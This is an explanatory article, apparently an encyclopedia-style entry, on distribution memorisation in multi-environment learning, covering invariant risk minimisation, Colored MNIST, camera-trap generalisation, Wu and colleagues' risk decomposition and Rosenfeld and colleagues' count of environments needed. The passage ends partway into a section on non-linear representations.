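# Distribution memorisation: how a model can fit every training environment and still fail on a new one

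## What does it mean to learn from several environments, and what can be memorised?

A machine-learning model trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or the levels of a game, is meant to learn what the sources share. In distribution memorisation, it instead learns a rule that fits every training source but fails on a new one. More data from the same sources does not help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) named the failure in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, by analogy with ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises individual training examples.

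Wildlife cameras give a fairly clean example. A camera trap stays in one spot and takes a picture when heat or motion triggers it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained an image classifier on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it at those ten and at nine others in the same region with the same animals. The classifier got the animal wrong in 19.06% of pictures taken at the training locations on days left out of the training set, and in 41.04% of pictures from the new locations.

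Background scenery, the usual explanation for the gap, probably accounts for only part of it. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, attributes the gap largely to models exploiting that background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the classifier was still more than twice as likely to err at a new location. Lighting, viewing angle and type of camera also vary from site to site, and those differences remain after cropping.

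Better models still have this problem. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on biological data, at 546 camera traps without further training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them but was only 50–80% at another 162. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, trained four models on two Japanese regions at a time and tested them on the third. With every model, scores on one region were 16 to 27 points lower than on the others. However, some of the largest drops reflect more than a change of scenery. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report a fall from 84.77% on African images to 16.17% on American ones, but the species also differ.

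### Environments, risk and the usual way to train

An *environment* is one source of data with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. Each camera location above is an environment. (Many papers say "domain".) The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss function, which is larger for worse predictions, and E is the average over the whole distribution of e. The risk is therefore the value the average loss would approach with unlimited data from e. A finite dataset gives only an estimate of it.

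Standard training uses *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the data from all training environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss, regardless of which environment each example came from. But people usually care about a *target environment*, a new one that contributed no training data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) define the goal as a low worst-case risk over a large set of environments, most of them unseen. A low average loss over the training environments does not guarantee this.

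We can split the predictor into two parts, f = w∘Φ. The *representation* Φ turns an input into features, and the *classifier* w, often a linear function, turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, w is typically the last layer. *Invariant features* have the same relation to the label in every environment, as an animal's body shape presumably does. *Environmental features*, such as the colour of the ground, have a relation to the label that varies between environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) chose "environmental" over the more common "spurious" because these features can have a real connection with the label.

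Two research problems share this set-up, and they differ in what the learner may see. In *domain generalisation* it gets labelled data from several training environments and nothing at all from the target. In *domain adaptation* it also gets some target data, usually inputs without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that with no target data a learner has to assume that something stays constant between training and target, since otherwise the training data would have no bearing on the target. Distribution memorisation is mainly a problem of domain generalisation. (Confusingly, Wu and colleagues have "domain adaptation" in their title, but their analysis of several sources assumes no target data.)

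### The hope behind invariance

Several environments can be better than one big one because a single environment may not show which feature a model should rely on. Wu and colleagues discuss a small example in which the inputs are points in a square. In the training environment, points at the upper left have label 1 and points at the lower right have label 0, so height and horizontal position each predict the label perfectly. In the target environment, the points lie at the upper right (label 1) and the lower left (label 0). Height still predicts the label, but horizontal position now gives the wrong answer every time. Unlabelled points from the target cannot show which coordinate to use, because each coordinate, taken alone, has the same spread of values as before. Labelled data from another environment could, provided the two coordinates predict different labels there.

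Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. Both datasets link cows to green, but the strength of the link changes, which is a hint that it may change again. Cows themselves look the same in both countries. A relation that holds across several environments is more likely to hold in the next one. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes the evidence that the link to green varies.

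*Environment conditional invariance* makes the idea exact. A representation Φ has this property over a set of environments if, for any two of them e and e′, any feature value r that occurs in both, and any label y,

Pr[ Yᵉ = y | Φ(Xᵉ) = r ] = Pr[ Yᵉ′ = y | Φ(Xᵉ′) = r ]

The definition requires a given feature value to imply the same label probabilities in every environment where it occurs, so it places no condition on a value that occurs in only one environment.

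Invariance alone is cheap. A representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies the definition whenever the labels have the same proportions everywhere, and it is useless. So a learner needs invariance and low risk together, and *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, combines them in one problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier v gives a lower Rᵉ(v∘Φ) than w does.

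Without the constraint, minimising the sum over training environments would be ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint admits only representations for which the same classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. Wu and colleagues show that this constraint amounts to environment conditional invariance if the loss rewards accurate probabilities, as cross-entropy and squared error do, and w can be whatever function of the features is needed.

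Solving that problem exactly is hard, because checking the constraint for each candidate Φ means solving another minimisation inside the first. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ] over Φ.

Now Φ outputs the prediction as a score, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The derivative shows whether the risk in environment e would fall if we scaled all the scores up or down slightly, making the model uniformly more or less confident. When the derivative is zero in every environment, the same level of confidence suits them all. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

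### A worked case: Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0–4 label 0 and digits 5–9 label 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. They also coloured each image, with red standing for label 1 and green for label 0. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the target environment.

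In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a learner that sees only this data should rely on colour. ERM does roughly that, and it reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the target, where random guessing would get 50%.

Comparing the two training environments gives colour away. Take a red image of a low digit. It has label 1 if its label flipped and its colour agrees with the label, which in the 90% environment has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. It has label 0 with probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. So the chance of label 1 is 0.225/0.3, or 3/4. In the 80% environment the same sum gives 4/7. The full set for low digits looks like this:

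| Environment | Chance of label 1 if green | Chance of label 1 if red | Chance of label 1, ignoring colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 90% | 1/28 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Training, colour right 80% | 1/13 | 4/7 | 1/4 |
| Target, colour right 10% | 3/4 | 1/28 | 1/4 |

A representation that keeps the colour breaks environment conditional invariance, since its columns differ between the two training rows. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies it, and goes on satisfying it in the target. The penalty in IRMv1 picks up the same discrepancy. A model that follows colour with 85% confidence is too timid for one training environment and too bold for the other, so the derivative is non-zero in both. Trained this way, the network scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the target, where the best possible colour-blind rule would get 75%. (On more realistic image collections,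 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful ERM was as good as anything.)

The result depends partly on the loss function. In both training environments, red images are more likely to have label 1 and green images label 0, whatever the digit. If the loss only counts mistakes, predicting from colour is therefore the best rule in each environment and satisfies the IRM constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that every optimal solution then follows colour. The instability of the link between colour and label shows up only in the label probabilities.

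The rescaling test in IRMv1 is also weaker than the full constraint. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the problem to two bits, shape and colour. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The best predictor that passes the rescaling test still uses colour. When colour is right only 10% of the time, that predictor has a squared-error loss of 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact IRM solution, which ignores colour.

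### Memorising samples and memorising distributions

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule can achieve on fresh images from the two training environments. The limit there is 85%, because the remaining labels disagree with the colour at random. The extra 2.4 points can only come from training images whose labels the network learned one by one. This is *sample memorisation*, which means fitting individual training examples by a rule that does not carry over to fresh examples from the same environment. More data fixes this, because with enough images the network can no longer store the exceptions. Until then, testing on held-out images from the same environments reveals the problem.

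The collapse to 17.1% is different, because another million images from the same two environments would not prevent it. They would only pin down the figure of 85% more precisely. Kamath and colleagues worked out what ERM does in the two-bit version of the original problem when it has the exact distributions, which amounts to unlimited data. It still follows colour, and it is wrong 90% of the time in the target environment. Its loss there is 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always answering zero. This failure is called *distribution memorisation*, which means fitting the training environments as whole distributions, by a rule that does not carry over to a new environment. Wu and colleagues write that the model "memorizes the entire distributions rather than the training samples".

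Testing on held-out data from the training environments does not reveal distribution memorisation, because a rule that fits a distribution also fits new samples from it. The camera-trap classifier had an error of 19.06% on unseen pictures from its training locations, but 41.04% on pictures from new locations.

In Colored MNIST, the invariance check rules out the colour rule only because colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. If it were right 90% of the time in both, shape and colour together would imply the same label probabilities in each. Environment conditional invariance would then hold exactly, and IRM would choose the colour rule just as ERM does, even with unlimited data. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require training environments that differ enough, and two random halves of one dataset count as one environment.

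Differences between the training environments are not always enough either. The invariance check compares only feature values that two environments share, and Kamath and colleagues note that when environments barely overlap, a representation can memorise them. Wu and colleagues prove that a predictor can have zero error and perfect invariance on every training environment and still do no better than guessing on the target environment.

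## How can a predictor be invariant on every training environment and still fail on a new one?

A predictor that passes the invariance check on every training environment can still fail on the target in two ways. It can identify which training environment an input comes from and apply that environment's own rule, or its predictions can be correct where there is training data and arbitrary elsewhere.

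### Recognising the environment

Suppose every image in the 90% environment of Colored MNIST had a white dot in its left corner, and every image in the 80% environment had one in its right corner. A representation that keeps the dot's position, the shape and the colour would then take the value (left, low digit, red) only in the 90% environment, and (right, low digit, red) only in the 80% environment. The invariance condition applies only to feature values that the environments share, and these two would share none. The representation would therefore satisfy the condition vacuously, even though keeping the colour broke it when there was no dot.

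The same trick works for any features. Let e(x) be the training environment that x comes from, let ψ(x) be any other features, and set Φ(x) = (e(x), ψ(x)). Feature values from two different environments always differ in their first part, so no value occurs in both. The definition therefore holds whatever ψ is, even if ψ(x) is the whole raw input. On top of Φ, a classifier can keep a separate rule for each environment:

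w(e, ψ) = the best prediction from ψ in environment e.

This classifier is optimal in every training environment, as the IRM constraint requires. No single rule on ψ has lower training risk, because this classifier uses the best rule for each environment. In the version with dots, exact IRM would therefore select it over the shape rule. The classifier would follow colour, which is more accurate than shape in both training environments but usually wrong in the target.

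Real data seldom identify the environment so clearly, though an X-ray image can contain clues to the hospital that took it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset, CMNIST+, in which colour reveals the environment most of the time. In one training environment 90% of the images have label 1, and in the other only 10% do, so knowing the environment is enough to predict 90% of the labels correctly. Shape again predicts 75%. In the strongest version of the dataset, 90% of label-1 images are green in the first environment and blue in the second, while 90% of label-0 images are red in both. Guessing the first environment for green and the second for blue or red is correct about 88% of the time. In the target environment, where the labels are balanced and the colours are distributed differently, using colour to guess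 the environment and then the environment to guess the label gives an accuracy of 35%.

IRM was less accurate in the target than a network given greyscale images, which reached about 73%. IRM reached 58.00% in a milder version of the dataset and 49.29% in the strongest. Its penalty still helped, since ERM reached only 24.61% in the strongest version.

However, these results are not a pure case of vacuous invariance. A few green images occur in the second environment, and only 10% of them have label 1, compared with 99% of green images in the first. An exact invariance check would therefore reject a predictor that guesses from colour. The penalty used in practice is softer, and the trained predictor still relied on colour a good deal.

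If a model recognises environments, its features must be distributed differently in each training environment, so a learner can detect and penalise this using the training data. Guo and colleagues added a term that pushes images with the same label towards the same feature distribution in both training environments. A representation that only identifies the environment cannot avoid this penalty. The better of their two variants raised IRM's accuracy from 58.00% to 70.15% in the milder version of CMNIST+, but made no difference in the strongest version.

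### Correct on the training data, arbitrary elsewhere

Matching the feature distributions gives no protection against a predictor that goes wrong only outside the training data. Wu and colleagues prove this under assumptions that are about as favourable to the learner as they could be. Labels are −1 or +1, and the predicted label is the sign of the classifier's output. They assume the following:

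- There is a true representation Φ\* and a linear classifier f\* that together make no errors in any environment, including the target.
- Φ\* satisfies environment conditional invariance over all environments, again including the target, and its features have the same distribution in every training environment.
- Training succeeds completely. It finds a predictor with zero error in every training environment, whose representation is invariant across them and has the same feature distribution in each.
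- The target's inputs may lie entirely outside the range of the training inputs.

Their Proposition 1 is that a predictor can meet all of these conditions and still have an error rate of 1/2 in the target, the same as random guessing.

The proof adds one bit to the true representation. Let v(x) = 0 if x can occur in a training environment and v(x) = 1 if x can occur in the target. No input can do both, so v is a legitimate function of the input. Now take

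Φ(x) = (Φ\*(x), v(x)) and f(Φ(x)) = f\*(Φ\*(x)) + 2v(x).

The new classifier is still linear. On any training input v is 0, so f gives the same output as f\* and makes no errors. On these inputs, Φ gives the same features as Φ\* with a zero appended. A constant carries no information, so Φ keeps both the invariance and the matching distributions of Φ\*.

On a target input v is 1, and f adds 2 to the correct output. If f\* outputs −1 or +1, then f outputs 1 or 3. Both are positive, so the predictor assigns label +1 to everything. When half of the target's labels are −1, it is wrong half of the time. (The loss function that Wu and colleagues print charges 2 for each mistake, so their "risk 1/2" is best read as an error rate.)

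Any number larger than every output of f\* would work in place of 2. A non-linear classifier could do worse on the target by returning f\* when v is 0 and −f\* when v is 1, which would make it perfect in training and wrong on every target input.

Wu and colleagues describe the representation as remembering whether an input comes from the target. This can happen even though the learner has never had any data from the target, because v can be any feature that is 0 throughout the training data and 1 in the new environment. For example, if none of the training cameras photographed snow, "there is snow on the ground" is such a feature, and the training pictures don't constrain how a classifier uses it.

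The good predictor and the bad one give identical outputs on every input that the training environments can produce, so a heavier invariance penalty cannot separate them. Restricting the representations or classifiers that the learner may use could exclude the bad predictor.

### The risk decomposition and the predictor adaptation gap

To show where that restriction enters, Wu and colleagues split the target risk into parts that a learner can measure in the training environments and one part that it cannot. Fix a representation Φ. For each training environment e, let wₑ be the best classifier on top of Φ in that environment, meaning the one that outputs the true label probabilities for each feature value. Write Rᵗ for the risk in the target, and use cross-entropy as the loss. Their bound is then

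max Rᵗ(wₑ∘Φ) ≤ max Rᵉ(wₑ∘Φ) + max [ L(e, e′) + S(e, e′) ] + G(Φ),

where each maximum runs over the training environments e and, in the middle term, over pairs e and e′.

The left side is the target risk of whichever training-optimal classifier does worst there. The first term on the right is the highest training risk. L + S is the extra risk from taking the classifier that is best in e and using it in e′:

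L(e, e′) + S(e, e′) = Rᵉ′(wₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ(wₑ∘Φ).

L is the part that comes from different label probabilities at the same feature value, and it is zero under environment conditional invariance. S is the part that comes from a different mix of feature values, and it is zero when the feature distributions match. Even if every feature value has the same label probabilities in both environments, e′ may contain more inputs whose labels are hard to predict.

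IRM acts on L but not on S. To test whether this matters, Wu and colleagues changed Colored MNIST so that one training environment had more low digits and the other had more high digits. IRM's accuracy in the target environment fell as the imbalance grew.

The last term, G(Φ), is the *predictor adaptation gap*:

G(Φ) = min over e′ of { max over e of [ Rᵗ(wₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ′(wₑ∘Φ) ] }.

The gap G is calculated by comparing the target with each training environment e′. For each e′, we find the largest amount by which any training-optimal classifier's risk is higher in the target than in e′. G is the smallest of these values, and the environment that gives it serves as the stand-in for the target. If G is small, a training-optimal classifier that does well in the stand-in will also do well in the target. Calculating G requires labelled data from the target, so the learner cannot do it during training.

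The proof is short. For any two training environments e and e′, the quantity Rᵗ(wₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ(wₑ∘Φ) equals

[ Rᵗ(wₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ′(wₑ∘Φ) ] + [ Rᵉ′(wₑ∘Φ) − Rᵉ(wₑ∘Φ) ].

The second bracket is L + S. The first is at most G(Φ) once we choose the best stand-in e′. Taking the worst case over e gives the bound.

The bound sorts the sources of error more than it predicts the target risk. Suppose training goes perfectly and L and S are both zero. Then all the training environments have the same best classifier and the same risk, and the gap G is the target risk minus the training risk. The bound reduces to "the target risk is at most the training risk plus the difference between them", which is always true. It is still useful because it separates the terms a learner can estimate and reduce, which are the training risk, L and S, from G, which contains everything that can still go wrong afterwards.

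The size of the gap depends on 𝒢, the set of representations the learner may choose from. The guarantee has to cover whichever representation training ends up with, so it depends on the largest G(Φ) in 𝒢, which adding representations can never lower. In Proposition 1, a learner restricted to Φ\* and f\* makes no errors anywhere. If the learner may also choose the version with one extra bit, along with classifiers that can use it, the worst-case error in the target rises from 0 to 1/2.

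A small set has its own cost, though. If it leaves out Φ\*, even the training risk may be high. Requiring invariance is one way to shrink the set without losing Φ\*, because it removes only those representations that violate the condition on the training data. In the original Colored MNIST that gets rid of colour. It would not get rid of v. (Wu and colleagues also use this reasoning to explain why IRMv1 worked better after a first stage of ordinary training, which left it a smaller neighbourhood to search.)

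All of this describes the worst case. A larger set allows the learner to make a bad choice but does not mean that it will.

The bound also assumes that all environments share the same feature values, since otherwise wₑ is undefined at some of the target's values. Proposition 1 violates this assumption. None of the target's feature values occur in training, so the definition of wₑ does not determine what the classifier does at those values, and adding 2 is one of infinitely many possibilities.

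### When the environments overlap

A sceptic might attribute the whole result to the strong assumption that some target inputs never occur in training. Wu and colleagues therefore give two examples in which every region that the target uses also has some probability in the training environments. One example is much more convincing than the other.

In the less convincing example, the input x is a number between −2 and 3. The label is 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, and 0 when x lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. Above 2 the label is a coin flip. These rules are the same in every environment. Only the share of inputs in each interval changes, with ε standing for a small number:

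| Environment | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 − 2ε | ε | ε |
| Second training environment | ε | 1 − 2ε | ε |
| Target | ε | ε | 1 − 2ε |

The feature Φ(x) = |x| drops the sign of x, which gives the two training environments identical feature distributions and loses nothing that helps predict the label. A predictor that outputs label 1 when |x| is at most 1 is right about every input up to 2 and wrong about half of those above 2. Its error rate is ε/2 in each training environment and (1 − 2ε)/2 in the target. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 0.5% and 49%.

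The predictor adaptation gap is therefore large. But no predictor can predict a coin flip, so even one trained on unlimited target data would not have a lower error rate. Wu and colleagues present the example as distribution memorisation. It does not qualify if the term means fitting the training environments with a rule that fails to carry over, because the rule |x| ≤ 1 does as well in the target as any rule can. A gap can be large simply because the target is harder. To detect memorisation, we would have to compare the predictor's error rate in the target with that of the best possible predictor there, and in this example the two are equal.

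The other example, which does involve a bad choice, is a variant of the earlier square, in which a learner must decide whether height or horizontal position predicts the label. Most training points now lie in the upper right, with label 1, or in the lower left, with label 0. A small share lies in the other two quadrants, whose labels form a chequerboard of four smaller squares, two labelled 1 and two labelled 0. The second training environment is the same except that the chequerboard labels are swapped.

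| Environment | Upper right | Lower left | Upper left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1/2 − ε, label 1 | 1/2 − ε, label 0 | ε, chequered | ε, chequered |
| Second training environment | 1/2 − ε, label 1 | 1/2 − ε, label 0 | ε, chequered, swapped | ε, chequered, swapped |
| Target | ε, chequered | ε, chequered | 1/2 − ε, label 0 | 1/2 − ε, label 1 |

The learner may classify points by applying a threshold to one coordinate. Almost every point in the right half of the square comes from the upper right and has label 1. The rest come from the chequered lower right, where half the labels are 1 at any given horizontal position. A point in the right half therefore has label 1 with probability 1 − ε, and swapping the chequerboard does not change that. So horizontal position satisfies environment conditional invariance on the two training environments, and by the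 same calculation, so does height. Both coordinates have identical distributions in the two environments, and both give an error rate of ε. Using both coordinates together would break the invariance, because each chequered point has opposite labels in the two environments.

In the target environment, most points lie in the lower right with label 1 or the upper left with label 0. Horizontal position still has an error rate of ε, but height now has an error rate of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, both features are wrong 1% of the time in training, but height is wrong 99% of the time in the target.

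The earlier version of the square needed labelled data from a second environment in which the coordinates disagreed about the label. This version has such points in both training environments, but their labels are split evenly and favour neither coordinate. If we swapped the roles of the two coordinates throughout the target, height would be the right choice, but the training data would look exactly the same. A learner can therefore choose between the coordinates only by using prior knowledge. The problem is easier in Proposition 1, where the bad predictor uses a feature that the good one doesn't, so a preference for fewer features would be enough to avoid it.

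### Does training find such a solution?

Proposition 1 proves only that training could return a failing predictor, not that it will. Someone could add a clause about snow to a good rule for recognising animals, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect a network to learn the amended rule.

*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) considers linear regression with an input coordinate that is 0 in all of the training data, as v is here. The coordinate contributes nothing to any training prediction, so the loss is the same for every value of its weight, and gradient descent leaves the weight where it started. The learner therefore gets the good predictor if the weight started at 0, and the one in the proposition if it started at 2. Most training starts from small random weights, and in the proposition a weight smaller than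 1 would not change the sign of any prediction.

A coordinate that varies only slightly in training is not much better than one that doesn't vary at all. The data do determine its weight, but if its standard deviation is σ, it takes on the order of 1/σ² examples to keep that weight from being large, as He and colleagues calculated. For σ = 0.01, that is around 10,000 examples. Gradient descent also slows down as the variation shrinks.

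A neural network would have to compute v from the input, and no training signal rewards it for doing so. Its output can still depend on directions in which the training data never vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when a two-layer network is trained on data in a linear subspace of the input space, its output can have a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, with high probability over the random starting weights. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger this gradient is, and small steps away from the data can then change the prediction.

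Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and measured how changes to the starting parameters affected the final ones. Along about 3,000 independent directions in parameter space, a change came through training almost intact. Shifting the trained parameters along those directions had virtually no effect on predictions for held-out digits, but it did affect predictions for white noise and for digits with inverted colours. So the random starting point partly determines what this network does far from its training data. However, the network is tiny, and white noise is a much stranger input than a photograph from a new camera.

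"Arbitrary elsewhere" may also be too pessimistic a description of larger networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards one constant, close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that means predicting each label with its overall frequency in the training data. In the image networks they examined closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominated the output. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

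This pattern makes a network's confidence better matched to its accuracy, but it does not make the network more accurate. When two labels are equally common, a constant prediction is wrong half of the time. The bad predictor in Proposition 1 has the same error rate, because it also gives every target input the same label. But a network that drifts towards 50–50 at least has low confidence in its predictions, whereas f\* + 2v predicts +1 with high confidence.

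In the quadrant example, the learner can fail without constructing a strange extra feature. It only has to pick the wrong one of two ordinary features that do equally well in training. Such ties seem to be common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when many predictors do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If only that performance guides the choice, the process returns an arbitrary one of them, and predictors that looked equivalent can behave very differently in deployment.

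*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example similar to the quadrants, but with trained models. The models learned to classify sequences of parentheses from 200,000 distinct examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires the parentheses to nest properly, while the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The test set consisted of sequences such as ")(", which satisfy the equal-count rule but not the nesting rule. Scored by the nesting rule, a model that had learned nesting got 100% and a model that had learned to count got 0%. The experiment supports the claim that rules can fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on new data, but it doesn't test invariance because it used a single training distribution and no invariance penalty.

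The order in which a learner sees the data can also affect which solution it finds. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, analysed matrix sensing, in which the learner must recover an unknown matrix from linear measurements of it. Their matrix is the sum of an invariant part and a part that changes with the environment but does not average out to zero. When trained on batches that mix all the environments, the learner recovers the invariant part plus the average of the changing part, and so it memorises. Under the right conditions, training with large steps on one environment at a time provably brings it close to the invariant part alone, because the changing part swings in a different direction with each new environment and the learner cannot fit it.

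The proof assumes that the changing part varies a lot between environments relative to its average, and that the step size falls within a certain range. Under these conditions, ordinary training can avoid memorisation without an explicit penalty. But the effect depends on variation among the training environments. In Proposition 1 the extra bit is 0 in every training environment, and in the quadrant example height predicts the label equally well in both, so there is no variation to suppress either feature.

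## Which training environments rule out the memorising solution?

Training environments can expose a bad feature only if they differ in how that feature relates to the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments this takes in a simple Gaussian model. If everything is linear, the learner needs one more environment than there are environmental features. If the representation can be any function, even many environments may not be enough.

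### The Gaussian model

Each example starts with a label y, either +1 or −1. The label sets the averages of two groups of features:

u ~ N(y·m, s²I) (the invariant features)

z ~ N(y·μₑ, σₑ²I) (the environmental features, of which there are dₑ)

Here N(a, b²I) stands for independent Gaussian features with means a and variance b². The invariant features have the same m and s² in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² vary between environments. The learner observes only x = f(u, z), where f mixes the features without losing information. It has unlimited data from E training environments, with each example tagged by environment.

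If μₑ changes sign in the target, the environmental features point to the wrong label, as colour does in Colored MNIST. The safe choice is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which makes the best use of u, ignores z, and has the same error rate in every environment.

For the linear theorem, both f and the representation Φ are linear, and the training means must not line up in a special way (an example follows below). The theorem has two parts:

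- If E > dₑ, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features. IRM then returns the optimal invariant predictor.
- If E ≤ dₑ, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM then returns a predictor that relies on environmental features.

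So IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor if and only if E exceeds dₑ.

The count comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Suppose we combine the environmental features into a single number t = p·z, where p is a vector of length 1. In environment e, t has mean y(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ², and the best classifier gives it the weight 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². The IRM constraint allows t if this weight is the same in every training environment. This gives one equation per environment, with the dₑ entries of p as unknowns. With dₑ environments or fewer, some p satisfies all the equations and gives a t that helps to predict the label. With more, there is generally no such p.

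In *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, Li, Shen and colleagues use the term *pseudo-invariant* for features like t, which are invariant across the training environments but not beyond them. They suggest fur colour in pictures of bears as a possible example. If all the training bears are black in every style of picture, black fur looks as reliable a sign of a bear as the animal's outline.

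### A case with two environmental features

Suppose the data have one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and two environmental features, both labels are equally common, and every variance is 1. The environmental means are (1, 0) in one training environment and (0, 1) in the other. Since there are as many training environments as environmental features (E = dₑ = 2), the theorem predicts that IRM will fail.

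The direction to look at is p = (1, 1)/√2, which gives t = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. For label +1, t has mean 1/√2, or about 0.71, in both training environments. Its best weight is therefore 1.41 in both, while the best weight for the invariant feature is 1. The predictor adds the two up,

score = u + 1.41t,

and predicts +1 when the score is positive. In the training environments, an example with label +1 has an average score of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, with a standard deviation of √3. The score falls below zero 19.3% of the time. The invariant feature alone would be wrong 30.9% of the time.

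Now suppose the target has environmental mean (−1, −1). For label +1, t has mean −1.41, so the average score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the predictor is wrong 80.7% of the time.

| Environment | Environmental mean | Best weight on t | Error using u alone | Error using u and t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 30.9% | 19.3% |
| Second training environment | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 30.9% | 19.3% |
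| Target | (−1, −1) | −2.83 | 30.9% | 80.7% |

IRM has no advantage over ERM in this case. The only other direction, (1, −1)/√2, points to opposite labels in the two environments, so its signal cancels out when we pool the data. ERM therefore gives it no weight and finds the same score as IRM. Penalising differences in risk between the training environments, a common alternative to the IRM constraint, wouldn't help either, because the risk is the same in both and the penalty is zero.

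Even on their own, the environmental features predict the training labels better than the invariant feature does. A predictor that uses only t has an error rate of 24.0% in training, compared with 30.9% for the invariant feature, but its error rate in the target is 92.1%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever t separates the labels more clearly than the invariant features do. In their simulations, this condition often held until the number of environments was close to dₑ.

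What happens if we also train on the environment with mean (−1, −1)? The best weight on t is −2.83 there and 1.41 in the other two, so t now breaks the constraint. No other mixture can replace it. Write the representation as Φ = Au + Bz. All the variances are equal, so one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if Bμₑ is the same in all three environments. B must then send the differences between the means, such as (1, −1) and (2, 1), to zero. Those two differences point in different directions and span the whole plane, so B is zero and the environmental features are gone. IRM returns the invariant feature, with an error rate of 30.9% in all three environments. (The general proof also assumes a condition on the variances that this case violates, but the direct argument doesn't need it.)

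A third environment rules out t only if its mean is off the straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (2, −1) is on that line, so if the third mean were there, t would again have mean 0.71 and best weight 1.41, and IRM would still use it. The theorem excludes this special alignment, which almost never occurs when the means are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested how many environments IRM needs by training it on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. With up to six environments, IRM did about as well as ERM, which failed badly when they reversed the environmental means, though with exactly six IRM occasionally found the invariant solution. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but training was still unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty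 weight and learning rate carefully.

Colored MNIST fits the same count, with one environmental feature and two training environments. The count is less promising for real photographs. If the linear model applied to the wildlife cameras, the ten training locations could rule out at most nine environmental features, and the sites could easily differ in more ways than that. However, the theorem is about the worst possible target. Bounds for randomly sampled environments are about typical targets, which can be much less demanding.

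### What a non-linear representation can hide

In the linear case, each new environment removes a direction, but a non-linear representation can treat each region of the feature space differently, so it can work well where the training data lie and badly everywhere else. Proposition 1 of Wu and colleagues used the same idea, but its target inputs could never occur in training. Here the features are Gaussian and can take any value in any environment, so every target input could occur in training, though it may be extremely rare.

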